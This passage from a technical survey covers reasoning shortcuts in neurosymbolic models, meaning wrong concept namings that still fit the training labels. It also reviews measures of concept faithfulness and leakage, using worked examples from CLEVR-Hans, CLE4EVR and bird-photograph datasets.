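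Training cannot favour the intended names either. Systems that combine a neural network with a logic program, such as DeepProbLog, usually compute the probability of a label by adding up all the concept combinations that lead to it:

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c) p(c | x).

If the network gives the first object probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for gray, red and blue, and the second 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the probability of "same colour" is 0.56 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.59. Swapping the names "gray" and "red" for both objects only reorders the terms, so the loss stays the same and gradient descent favours neither naming.

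### The formal definition

Marconato, Teso, Vergari and Passerini formalised reasoning shortcuts in 2023. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) restates the definition and introduces rsbench, a set of test tasks based on it.

Let c be the true concepts of an image and β the rule that turns concepts into a label. The theory assumes that the image determines c and that c determines the label. A trained extractor outputs α(c), where α is a map from true concepts to predicted ones. The model gets every training label right if

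β(α(c)) = β(c) for every c in S,

where S contains the concept combinations that occur in the training images. The intended α leaves every concept unchanged. Any other α that meets the condition is a reasoning shortcut. If A is the set of maps that the network can learn, the number of maps that fit the labels is

N = Σ_{α in A} 1[β(α(c)) = β(c) for every c in S],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. N includes the intended map, so there are N − 1 shortcuts, and the task is free of them if N = 1. In the colour example N is 6.

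CLEVR-Hans tests for the opposite mistake, applying a wrong rule to correct concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that researchers usually train CLEVR-Hans models with complete concept labels, which hides whether reasoning shortcuts would arise without those labels.

Suppose someone gave a model the three true rules of CLEVR-Hans3 and trained its extractor on class labels alone. The only colours in the rules are blue and yellow, so the extractor could give each of the other six colours any of the six remaining names without changing a label. That makes 6⁶ = 46,656 possible assignments. "Gray" could mean purple, or several colours at once, and a person looking for the confounder by name would then look at the wrong concept.

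### What the count for CLE4EVR measures

CLE4EVR is the rsbench task that most resembles CLEVR. Its objects come in ten shapes, ten colours, two materials and three sizes, and by default an image is positive if at least two objects share both colour and shape.

According to Bortolotti and colleagues, once the training images include all colours and shapes, the only remaining shortcuts attribute one object's properties to another. This conflicts with the colour example. The rule depends only on which objects share a colour or shape, so consistently renaming the ten colours and ten shapes leaves every label unchanged. There are 10! × 10! (about 13 trillion) ways to assign the names, and only one is correct. The claim could hold only if something besides the labels determined the names.

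Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, report far fewer shortcuts for CLE4EVR, 5,759, but they count something different. Their version has two objects with four attributes each, so the network has eight outputs. A map determines which attribute of which object each output stands for. For example, the output for the first object's colour might stand for the second object's shape. There are 8! = 40,320 one-to-one maps. Of these, 5,760 (one in seven) fit the labels, and all but the intended one are shortcuts. If several outputs may stand for the same attribute, there are at least 10,000 shortcuts, the number at which the search stopped.

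Takemura and colleagues also used four hand-made scenes instead of a full training set, and their rule compares material as well. Adding scenes could lower their count but not raise it. The count leaves out renamings of colours, which no number of scenes would remove.

Two slots can exchange everything they hold without error because their order is arbitrary, but exchanging only their colours would wrongly turn a gray cube and a red sphere into a red cube and a gray sphere. In a scene with just these two objects, this error would not change the CLE4EVR label.

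### What creates shortcuts and what removes them

The number of shortcuts depends on the rule, the training data, the maps the network can learn and the loss function. Bortolotti and colleagues wrote countrss, a program that runs before any training and counts the maps that fit a task. They demonstrate it on images of three handwritten digits, each 0 or 1. The label is positive under the AND rule if all three digits are 1, and under the XOR rule if the number of ones is odd.

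| Training data | Maps that fit AND | Maps that fit XOR |
|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | 6 | 24 |
| One positive example | 48 | 192 |
| One negative example | 336 | 192 |

These figures, which Bortolotti and colleagues call counts of shortcuts, include the intended map. They can be checked by hand. Each output responds to a different digit, which allows six orders, and each can translate the two digit values in four ways, so there are 6 × 4³ = 384 candidates. With complete data, AND leaves only the six orders. XOR also allows the network to swap 0 and 1 in any two of the three digits, because the two errors cancel, so each order has four valid versions.

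If gray and red objects never appear together in the colour example, the extractor can give both colours the same name without making a mistake in training. This raises N from 6 to 12. The six additional maps would mislabel a new image with a gray and a red object, so better data would expose them, but never the original five shortcuts.

*Separate processing of objects.* A network that describes both objects at once can assign names to each pair of colours independently. It could call a gray and a red object "blue and gray" and a gray and a blue object "red and blue". Three of the nine pairs have equal colours and six have different ones, so 3³ × 6⁶, or about 1.26 million, maps fit the labels. Describing each object with the same network, as slot models do, reduces this to six. (The formula that Bortolotti and colleagues print for networks without such restrictions overcounts. For XOR with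 two digits it gives 256, which is every possible map, including those with wrong labels.)

*Concept labels.* Labelling one object "gray" leaves two possible namings, and labelling another "red" leaves only the intended one, provided that the network applies the names consistently. Takemura and colleagues prove that, in general, if N namings fit and each label has r possible values, identifying the right naming takes at least log_r N labels in the worst case. Here that is 1.6, which rounds up to two labels. Bortolotti and colleagues consider concept labels the only generally reliable protection. The few labelled images that Tiwari and colleagues used to tie blocks to attributes serve the same purpose.

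A second task can replace some of these labels. If the model also had to answer "does the image contain a gray object?", that would fix the name "gray", and only red and blue could still be swapped. Reconstructing the image helps less. It discourages the extractor from merging gray and red, because the decoder needs each object's colour to draw it, but the decoder can just as easily learn to draw "red" objects in gray.

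Another option is to require the network to use every name exactly once. This reduced the number of shortcuts from 35 to one in one of Takemura and colleagues' arithmetic tasks, and left none in two others. It removes none in the colour example because all five shortcuts already use each name once.

### Wrong concepts in trained models

Training may not find a shortcut even when one exists, so Bortolotti and colleagues also trained several systems. In MNAdd-EvenOdd, a system must add two handwritten digits, and each training pair contains either two even or two odd digits. In Kand-Logic, it must decide whether small groups of coloured shapes follow the same pattern, such as "all colours different". The table gives F1 scores in percent for labels and concepts.

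| System | EvenOdd: labels | EvenOdd: concepts | Kand-Logic: labels | Kand-Logic: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 94 | 6 | 87 | 25 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 66 | 5 | 77 | 35 |
| Concept bottleneck model with some concept labels | 89 | 44 | 36 | 59 |

DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks (which turns logical rules into a differentiable loss) were given the correct rule but no concept labels. DeepProbLog got most sums right but identified hardly any digits correctly. The bottleneck model was not given the rule and had to learn it. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute its poor label score on Kand-Logic to a final layer that was too simple for the pattern.

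The Kand-Logic result is the most relevant to slots. The three systems in the table received each shape already cut out of the image and described one at a time, which is what perfect object separation would provide, but the concepts were still mostly wrong.

Bortolotti and colleagues tested a changed rule in a third task, SDD-OIA, which uses computer-generated street scenes. DeepProbLog's label score fell from 80% to 62% when they introduced an emergency rule like the one in the car example.

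They also measure *concept collapse*, the share of concept values that the model never uses. DeepProbLog used only about half of the ten digits on MNAdd-EvenOdd. High collapse is a useful warning sign, but low collapse is little evidence that the model learned the right concepts, because a model that swaps gray and red everywhere has a collapse of zero.

### Why it is hard to certify a task

Knowing before training that a task has no shortcuts would be useful, but Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task has none is coNP-complete, even when only one-to-one maps are allowed.

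Once someone has found a shortcut, it is easy to confirm by checking that the wrong map still gives the right labels. Proving that a task has no shortcut means ruling out every wrong map, and ten outputs already allow more than 3.6 million one-to-one maps. The theorem implies that no method can quickly decide, for every task, whether it has a shortcut unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

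The proof translates any logical formula into a task whose shortcuts correspond exactly to the ways of making the formula true, so the task is free of shortcuts only if the formula is contradictory. A fast method for certifying that tasks are free of shortcuts would therefore also recognise every contradictory formula quickly, which is a standard hard problem. Counting the shortcuts is at least as hard.

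The theorem concerns the worst case, and many tasks are easy. Takemura and colleagues' program took about half a second or less on each of eight tasks. But these times are weak evidence of how quickly it could certify that a large task has no shortcuts. In most of the tasks the program found shortcuts, which is easier than proving there are none, and it stopped after finding 10,000. The two tasks it certified as free of one-to-one shortcuts have only four and five outputs.

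Testing only for swapped pairs of concepts can also miss errors. Suppose three outputs should stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rule requires each to be one higher than the one before, with 0 following 2. The intended values 0, 1, 2 fit, but so do 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1. Swapping any two values breaks the rule, so this test would not detect either alternative.

When Takemura and colleagues' program finds a shortcut, they remove it by fixing the meaning of one output at a time. Three of the four arithmetic tasks needed one fixed output, and the other needed two. A task with real street scenes needed all 21, which amounts to labelling every concept. For CLE4EVR, choosing at random which outputs to fix succeeded in 80% of runs and needed about seven of the eight. The more systematic version reportedly failed to remove the shortcut within 100 steps. This is puzzling, because each step should fix another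 output, so no shortcut should be possible after eight steps.

### Prototypes from one labelled example

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, try to fix the names with very few labels. Their network turns an input into a vector z, called an embedding, with a separate network for each group of mutually exclusive concepts, such as the colours. The prototype of a concept is the average embedding of its labelled examples. With one labelled gray object, the prototype for "gray" is simply the embedding of that object. The probability of concept c depends on the distance to its prototype p_c:

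p(c | x) = exp(−‖z − p_c‖²) / Σ_k exp(−‖z − p_k‖²).

If an object's squared distances to the gray, red and blue prototypes are 0.5, 2 and 3, the probabilities are 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06. The logical rule then computes the image's label from these probabilities, and training adjusts the network so that the computed labels are correct for images of the unlabelled objects.

To call all gray objects "red", the network would have to embed them near the labelled red object and away from the labelled gray one. The same network also embeds the labelled objects, so a change that moves the other gray objects tends to move the labelled gray object and its prototype with them. This makes the wrong naming harder to learn than in an ordinary network, which can memorise a few labelled examples as exceptions.

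Andolfi and Giunchiglia used one labelled example per concept to raise DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic and from 4% to 96% on MNAdd-EvenOdd. Bortolotti and colleagues measured scores close to these starting values without any concept labels, so the gains seem to come from both the labels and the prototypes.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia's theoretical explanation is less convincing than their results. They prove that each training step depends on how close an object is to every prototype, and contrast this with standard networks. But expanding the squared distances cancels ‖z‖² and leaves an ordinary softmax over linear scores, with weights 2p_c, so any network with such a last layer has the same kind of update. The difference is that the weights here come from labelled examples and cannot change independently of them.

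The count of remaining shortcuts assumes that the embeddings are separable, meaning that all objects with the same concept lie closest to the same prototype. If this holds and every concept has a label, only the intended map remains. In practice, the method needs only two labelled concepts per group to run. It then starts the missing prototypes at random points near the average of the known ones, but which concepts the missing ones represent depends on the rule again.

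Separability is a strong assumption when attributes occur together. Suppose the only labelled gray object is a cube and the only labelled red object is a sphere. The network that should group objects by colour could group them by shape and still fit both examples. The rule would have to correct this, which is possible only if the training images include enough red cubes and gray spheres.

### Learning objects from image labels and a program

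Prototypes still require a few concept labels, and the Kand-Logic experiments with DeepProbLog as a baseline began with objects that were already separate. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) presents a network that learns both the objects and their concepts from image labels and a logic program. The network proposes slots, then estimates each slot's attributes and its "objectness", a variable the paper introduced to represent whether the slot holds a real object. It passes these probabilities to the program, which computes the label, and the error in that label trains the whole chain.

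This gives slot attention information that reconstruction doesn't provide. A counting rule fails when an object is split between two slots, so training on the rule's labels discourages such splits. But the labels correct only what the rule uses. A model that counts metal objects could treat every rubber object as background and still predict every label correctly, unless another part of training, such as reconstruction, prevented it.

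The approach therefore assumes that the program is correct and that its labels depend on the concepts in enough detail to fix their meanings. Addition meets the second assumption if the same network reads both digits and the training data include every pair. Two images of a 3 must then add up to 6, so the network has to read each as a 3, and the same holds for every other digit. The rule for class 1 of CLEVR-Hans, "a large cube and a large cylinder", does not meet it, because swapping the two shapes leaves the rule unchanged. A model trained on that label alone could classify every cube as a cylinder and every cylinder as a cube.

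## Measuring whether extracted concepts are faithful

Suppose a model puts an image in class 1, and its explanation lists "large cube" and "large cylinder". A person who relies on this explanation assumes that the entry "cube" means cube and carries no other information (*concept faithfulness*), and that the predictor computed the label from the listed entries (*explanation faithfulness*). Either can fail without the other. The car that stops for pedestrians because its "red light" concept is active has a faithful explanation built on an unfaithful concept, which is a reasoning shortcut. A model that fills in its object table correctly but computes the label straight from the pixels has faithful concepts but an unfaithful explanation.

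### Matching codes to known attributes

If an extractor has an entry called "gray", researchers can compare it directly with the true colours. Discovered codes have no names, so they first have to match codes to attributes. Take four codes and 300 objects, with invented counts:

| | Gray objects | Red objects | Blue objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | 90 | 5 | 0 |
| Code 2 | 10 | 95 | 0 |
| Code 3 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
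| Code 4 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

With one code per colour, the best matching gets 245 objects right, or 82%. If several codes may stand for the same colour, code 4 also counts as blue and accuracy rises to 95%. This looser rule doesn't penalise a method for splitting blue into two shades, but it can inflate accuracy when there are many codes, up to 100% if every object has its own. Fitting the matching on some objects and testing it on others prevents this. The decision trees that predicted attributes from the Neural Concept Binder's codes also allow many codes per colour, and they can combine several blocks.

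High accuracy means the codes contain the colour, but they may also contain other information. Matching also does not detect swapped names. This is harmless for codes without names, but a model that labels gray objects "red" and red objects "gray" would also score 100%.

### DCI for a small table

DCI, which Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018, tests whether each attribute has its own place in the representation. Researchers train a probe, a simple model such as a random forest, to predict each known attribute from the representation. They then record how much each block contributed to each prediction. For three blocks and two attributes, these importances might be:

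| | Colour | Shape | Disentanglement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Block B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.3 |
| Block C | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Completeness | 0.39 | 0.54 | | |

*Disentanglement* looks along the rows. Each row is rescaled to proportions p that add up to one, and the block's score is

1 + Σ p log p,

with the number of attributes as the base of the logarithm. Block A serves only colour and scores 1. Block B's proportions are 2/3 and 1/3, close to an even split, so it scores 0.08. The overall score weights each block by its share of the total importance, as *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) describes, which gives 0.72 here.

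*Completeness* applies the same formula to the columns, with the number of blocks as the base of the logarithm. Colour depends on two blocks and scores 0.39, shape scores 0.54, and the average is 0.47. *Informativeness* is one minus the probe's prediction error, so it depends on the probe used. *DCI-ES* (2022) points out that a probe with too little capacity underestimates how much information the representation holds.

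Middling scores are hard to interpret. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) objects that the entropy in the formula penalises a dimension that captures one attribute well and all others equally poorly, and gives an example in which a suitable representation scores only 0.6. A block that mainly captures colour can score even lower. With an importance of 0.7 for colour and 0.1 for each of three other attributes, it scores 0.32.

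Even perfect scores do not show whether the values within a block are easy to tell apart. A colour block that does not mix colour with other attributes could still place gray and brown so close together that a later clustering step merges them.

### DCI for unordered slots

An ordinary probe reads the cube's colour from the same place in every image's representation, but the cube can be in any slot. *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (Dang-Nhu, 2021) solves this by alternately fitting a probe and reordering each image's slots to minimise the probe's error.

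Summing the importances then gives separate scores for two kinds of mixing. The sum over properties within each slot shows whether each object has its own slot, and the sum over slots shows whether colour and shape are separate within them.

Dang-Nhu tested MONet, GENESIS and IODINE, slot models that predate slot attention or do without it. On Multi-dSprites, a dataset of flat shapes, disentanglement between objects reached about 90%. On CLEVR6 it was about 50%, which he considers decent because the logarithm pushes scores down. If two of six slots influence each object equally, for instance, the score is 1 − log₆ 2, or 61%. (The paper gives 57%, which is the value for five slots.)

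These scores ranked the trained models on Multi-dSprites very differently from the adjusted Rand index, which compares segmentation masks. IODINE had a low index but separated the objects' information well. A mask can have blurred edges while its slot still describes one object, so mask quality is a poor substitute for testing the slot's contents.

SysBinder and LinSlot also report DCI, and both scored well on disentanglement in simple scenes.

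### A "gray" score that carries the class

*Leakage* is information in a concept's value, beyond the concept itself, that the predictor can exploit. In the next table, both classes contain equal numbers of gray and non-gray objects, yet a "gray" score between 0 and 1 leaks the class while identifying gray perfectly.

| | Score in class 1 | Score in class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gray object | 0.9 | 0.7 |
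| Other object | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Thresholding the "gray" score at 0.5 gives every object the right colour. But scores of 0.9 and 0.3 occur only in class 1, so a predictor with a hidden layer could infer the class from this score alone. Training the extractor and predictor together encourages such scores, because the label error is also used to update the extractor and a small shift in the "gray" score adds little penalty.

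Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use two measures of leakage. Let c be a concept's true value, ĉ the predicted value and y the label. The mutual information I(a; b) is the amount by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and the entropy H is the uncertainty to begin with. *Concept-task leakage* is then

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)).

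In the example, the true colour reveals nothing about the class and the score reveals everything, so CTL is 1, its maximum. *Inter-concept leakage* compares two predicted concepts with their true values in the same way:

ICL = max(0, [I(ĉ₁; ĉ₂) − I(c₁; c₂)] / √(H(ĉ₁) H(ĉ₂))).

It would be positive if, say, large gray objects received higher "gray" scores than small ones, so that the score also revealed size.

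A low CTL can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.098 for a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector. ECBM, a third architecture, scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. CTL is also computed for one concept at a time. If two entries agreed in every class 1 image and disagreed in all others, each alone could carry no information about the class, even though the two together would determine it.

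### Why discrete values still leak

Rounding the "gray" score to 0 or 1 removes the leak in the table, but class information can still leak through the extractor's errors. If an extractor called brown cubes "gray" more often in class 1 than in other classes, the rounded entry would still carry some of that information, and many entries together can carry a lot of it.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured this on CUB, the dataset of bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, which has 112 attributes and 200 species. They trained a linear probe to predict the species from a CEM's concept scores. When the CEM had learned from annotations of individual photographs, rounding the scores lowered the probe's accuracy from 52.2% to 38.8%. When it had learned from the usual labels, accuracy hardly changed (69.7% before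 rounding and 69.5% after). Those labels are identical for all photographs of a species, so the correct list of zeros and ones is itself a code for the species.

The same caution applies to slots. Stammer and colleagues' 2021 model kept only the most probable shape, size and colour, which prevents information from leaking through graded scores for a concept such as "gray". The Neural Concept Binder's codes are also discrete, but they can encode far more than an object's four attributes.

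### When one concept stands in for another

An extractor can also predict a concept from something that usually accompanies it. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) studied this in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, using the CLEVR image generator and six shapes as concepts. For each pair of shapes, they generated 10,000 images in which either both shapes appeared or neither did. They trained a network on these images to predict which shapes were present, then tested it on images without the correlation.

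| Pair in training | Accuracy for the first shape | Accuracy for the second shape |
|---|---|---|
| Cube and torus | 44.0% | 99.9% or higher |
| Icosphere and torus | 43.1% | 99.5% |
| Cube and cone | 45.1% | 99.8% |
| Cube and sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% |

The 44% for the cube is consistent with a network that reports a cube whenever the image contains a torus. If test images contain two, three or four different shapes equally often, "cube present" and "torus present" are both true or both false in 7/15, 6/15 and 7/15 of them respectively, or 44.4% on average. With the cube and sphere, the network seems to have learned each shape only partly.

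Training with cubes and tori always together also reduced accuracy for cylinders to 77.2%, though cylinders were not part of the correlation. Training a separate network for each shape restored cylinder accuracy to about 98%, so the shared features probably caused the drop.

With all the training data, accuracy for the icosphere fell only when its correlation with the torus reached about 0.9, but with less data it fell at lower correlations. Giving more weight to images with only one of the two shapes raised icosphere accuracy from 71.9% to 80.6% at a correlation of 0.94.

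When two concepts are correlated in the training images, a model may learn to predict one from the other. Ordinary test images contain the same correlation, so they do not reveal this problem. Heidemann and colleagues propose comparing a concept's accuracy on images where both concepts are present or both absent with its accuracy on images where only one is present. A large difference suggests that the model is using one concept to predict the other. The test needs enough images with only one of the concepts, and these are scarce when the correlation is strong.

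For gray and large cube, the corresponding test objects are large cubes in other colours and gray objects other than large cubes, and CLEVR-Hans3 has many of both. Suppose again that half of the images in classes 2 and 3 contain one large cube in a random colour, and that scenes have 6.5 objects on average. The correlation between "gray" and "large cube" across all training objects is then only about 0.35, so an extractor trained on these images with full object labels should be able to learn both concepts. If large cubes were always gray and no other objects were, the extractor could learn the colour alone and predict a large cube wherever it detected gray.

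Heidemann and colleagues tested only networks with one list of concepts per image. Slots should help with pairs such as cube and torus, because the two objects are in different slots, but much less with gray and cube, which describe the same object and share a slot.

### Whether a concept responds to its own region

Another test removes the evidence for a concept and checks whether the concept's score falls. When Heidemann and colleagues edited the bill out of a bird photograph, their model still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. For two of these concepts, it did so even when they removed the head.

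Saralajew and colleagues did this on a larger scale by blurring the body part that each concept describes. The CEM's concept scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034 on average, hardly more than when they blurred a random region. The predicted species still changed in 19.4% of cases, and a person watching the concept scores would not have seen why.

For comparison, a second model computes each concept from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels. Its scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell by 0.437. Since each concept comes from a known patch, it is possible to check whether that patch lies near the right body part. After training on species labels, the patch was close enough for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model often used the head to predict the colour of the body, wings or tail, because the head reveals the species, which determines all the labels. Training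 on annotations of individual photographs gave 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but results for tails (8%) and legs (4%) remained poor.

Small patches limit where a concept's evidence can come from, but the labels determine which patch the model uses. Slots impose a similar limit, since a slot that covers only a cube prevents the extractor from inferring the cube's colour from a cylinder.

Tests that blur an object cannot separate the concept "gray" from the concept "cube", since blurring a gray cube removes both. In rendered scenes, researchers can instead redraw the cube in red and check that only the concept entries for colour change.

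### Changing a concept and watching the label

Explanation faithfulness depends on the predictor, so the natural test is to change the cube from gray to red in the object table, as suggested earlier for CLEVR-Hans, and see whether the predicted class changes. Unlike the validation-test gap, this *intervention* works even if every available image is confounded. However, it shows only that the predictor uses the colour, and someone still has to know that it shouldn't.

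Removing an entry without replacing it is less reliable. A cube with no colour is an input that the predictor never met in training, so a changed label may be a reaction to the strange input. An unchanged label is also ambiguous when several entries mean the same thing, as C4, O13 and P6 do in the Neural Concept Binder's codes. (The completeness and soundness scores of the Neural Concept Verifier come from a related test, in which the predictor sees only selected concepts.)

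A cruder test replaces the whole set of concepts. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, used random strings and terms from Roman law as "concepts" for ImageNet100, a set of everyday photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy stayed above 85%. In the models they examined, one matrix W_c turns image features h into concept values and another, W_f, turns those into class scores:

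W_f (W_c h) = (W_f W_c) h.

The two matrices are equivalent to a single matrix, so with enough concepts the model can behave like an ordinary linear classifier, regardless of how the concepts are named. Tapli and colleagues add a nonlinear layer before the concepts, which prevents this collapse but not leakage through the concept values.

Interventions also fail when concepts leak. In the "gray" table above, a gray object in class 2 has a score of 0.7. If a person confirms that the object is gray by setting the score to 1, the new score is closer to 0.9, which the predictor associates with class 1, than to 0.7. The predictor could then choose the wrong class even though the person identified the colour correctly.

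### Distance from the true rule

Stammer and colleagues compared their model's explanations with the rules of CLEVR-Hans3. The true explanation e has a 1 for every table entry in the rule and a 0 elsewhere, and ê holds the model's importance scores from integrated gradients. The distance for one image is

Σⱼ |eⱼ − êⱼ|.

The table shows the average over the test images before and after correcting the model with the true rules. The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, give the part of the distance that comes from entries outside the rule.

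| | Before | After | Reduction | Outside the rule, before | Outside the rule, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 6.57 | 2.37 | 64% | 3.60 | 1.11 |
| Class 2 | 4.58 | 1.09 | 76% | 2.45 | 0.32 |
| Class 3 | 3.81 | 0.68 | 82% | 1.24 | 0.16 |

Before correction, the two classes with a confounder had the most importance outside the rule, as expected from a model that relies on shortcuts. But the cube's "gray" entry can add at most 1 to the distance, so most of the 3.60 in class 1 must come from other entries. The distance therefore does not measure how much the model relied on gray. The reductions are also not independent evidence of faithfulness, because the correction trained the model to achieve them.

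The distance depends on the scale of the scores. The idealised predictor from the section on correction gives each of the four entries in the intended rule a score of 0.25. Its distance is therefore 3.0, even though it follows the rule exactly. The narrower rule, with five scores of 0.2, has a distance of 3.4. Rescaling the scores as in the section on correction avoids this problem.

A small distance between the explanation and the true rule is reassuring only if integrated gradients correctly identify what the predictor used. A faithful explanation of a predictor that relies on a shortcut would be far from the true rule. Interventions can help check the attributions, since editing an entry with a high score should change the output.

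### The dispute over leakage

Most work on concept models treats leakage as a fault. Moreau and colleagues add a squared version of CTL to the training loss of a model that classifies news articles from text and images. They find that poorly predicted concepts leak more, and that concepts which leak information about the label also tend to leak information about each other. However, their "true" concept values are similarity scores from pretrained models, so their measure does not count any class information already in those scores. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead penalises the information that concepts carry about the image, while preserving what they carry about the label. It reports less leakage and higher accuracy for six types of model on three datasets.

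Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary when the concepts do not fully determine the label. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales must get the missing information from somewhere. He calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions:

- *Sufficiency:* the extra part of the representation contains the information about the label that the concepts lack.
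- *Localisation:* the information about each concept stays in the part that a person changes during an intervention.

To encourage this, he trains the model to predict the label correctly after all its concept values have been replaced with the true ones. If z is the extra part, the added loss is the average of

L(y, f(c, z)).

His main experiment used CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model had those concepts alone, and the other also had 500 unrestricted values.

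| | With 500 extra values | Concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept score (area under the ROC curve) | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The concept score measures how well the model ranks images with a concept above those without it, so the extra values barely lower it. Interventions also improved the leaky model's predictions. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the two predictors. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same. The average was 4.45 for two training runs of the concepts-only model and 2.01 for a leaky model without the added loss.

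This suggests that the two models use the concepts similarly, but not that the concepts explain the leaky model's decisions. The additional 26 points of accuracy depend on the 500 other values, whose small weights can add up. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that explanations from such a model are partial, but argues that a less accurate model with the same 22 concepts explains no more. He also sets aside the concern that leakage makes shortcuts easier, arguing that shortcuts affect neural networks in general.

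Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, reply that correcting concepts can still make predictions worse. They prove that a correction can increase the squared error by any amount even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly. The correction changes the concept but leaves z unchanged, and the predictor may handle the new combination badly. Espinosa Zarlenga himself says that his conditions cannot guarantee useful interventions without a suitable predictor, which weakens the theorem as a refutation.

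Their more practical objection is that the added loss covers only the case where all concepts are correct, not *partial* interventions. With hundreds of concepts, a person will correct only a few. In the earlier task of deciding whether two objects have the same colour, a model that calls two gray objects "red" gives the right answer. Correcting one of them makes the answer wrong, and correcting the other makes it right again. Verghese and colleagues therefore penalise every increase in the loss as more concepts are corrected. In their experiments, combining this penalty with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss made harmful partial corrections much rarer and less severe, without reducing accuracy.

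The argument that leakage can be benign depends on the concept list being incomplete. It does not apply to CLEVR-Hans3, where the true object list determines the class and a model needs no extra information. It is much stronger for photographs, where no list of concepts is likely to be complete.

### Where the accuracy on bird photographs comes from

Saralajew and colleagues do not want to remove all leakage either, but they argue that researchers should find out where a model's accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. They first trained classifiers on only the human annotations of each photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, while the concept models they tested reached 73% to 77% with the usual species labels. The annotations are noisy because a single crowd worker described each photograph, so 37.5% is a reference point, not an upper limit.

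Another problem is that the concept labels for a species match the annotations of individual photographs in only about 82% of cases, partly because a leg or tail is often hidden. A model that predicted only visible concepts should therefore agree with the species labels about 82% of the time. The tested models agreed about 95% of the time, so they must have inferred some concepts from the species.

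Some of the CEM's accuracy bypassed its concept scores. It identified 76.9% of the birds, but a probe that received only the scores identified 69.7%. To see how class information enters the scores themselves, Saralajew and colleagues varied how much of the image each concept could depend on:

| Image area behind each concept | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
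| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Much of the species information seems to come from outside the small region that a concept describes, but part of the decline must be due to the concepts becoming less accurate. Training the 33-pixel model on species and concepts together raised species accuracy to 55.0% but lowered concept accuracy to 70.6%, which suggests that the label error had changed what the concepts meant.

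Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the 33-pixel model's scores carry about as much species information as the annotations. This is only loosely true, because the model's accuracy was 43% with species labels and 25% with annotations of individual photographs, compared with the 37.5% reference. They did not test interventions directly.

### Which measures apply to slots

The evidence for slot-based extractors covers only some of these measures.

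| Measure | Results for slot-based models | Results for models with one concept list per image |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against known attributes | SlotVAE, D-OCB, Neural Concept Binder | Yes |
| DCI | SysBinder, LinSlot, MONet, GENESIS, IODINE | Yes |
| CTL and ICL | None in the studies above | Yes |
| Removing or blurring a concept's region | None in the studies above | Yes |
| Accuracy when only one of two correlated concepts is present | None in the studies above | Yes |
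| Interventions | Swapped blocks and deleted symbols | Yes, including partial corrections |
| Distance from the true rule | The 2021 model for CLEVR-Hans | None in the studies above |

Leakage scores would need some adaptation because a class label belongs to the whole image, while each slot describes one object. The "gray" score averaged over all slots might carry little information about the class even if the large cube's score predicted it perfectly. Researchers would therefore have to match slots to objects first and measure leakage for large cubes separately.

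Even then, a leakage score would not detect the shortcut that CLEVR-Hans tests for. CTL subtracts the information that the true concept carries about the label, and in the confounded images the cube's true colour is already highly informative about the label. An extractor that predicts "gray" perfectly therefore has no leakage, regardless of how the predictor uses that entry.

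## What slot-based extractors miss in rendered scenes

A person can find a shortcut in an explanation only if the extractor represents the confounder with an entry she can recognise. Even in CLEVR, where every object has four simple attributes besides its position, extractors do this better for some attributes than others.

### Reliability by attribute

Tiwari and colleagues published separate results for each attribute. The table shows the percentage accuracy of D-OCB, their slot model for training with few labels. The size figure in the last row is calculated from the published mean.

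| | Size | Shape | Colour | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 33 | 13 | 50 |
| Ordinary encoder, 15% of labels | 94.5 | 88.6 | 84.0 | 93.4 |
| DINO encoder, 5% of labels | 97.6 | 95.1 | 75.4 | 97.1 |
| DINO encoder, 15% of labels | 97.6 | 95.8 | 84.6 | 97.2 |

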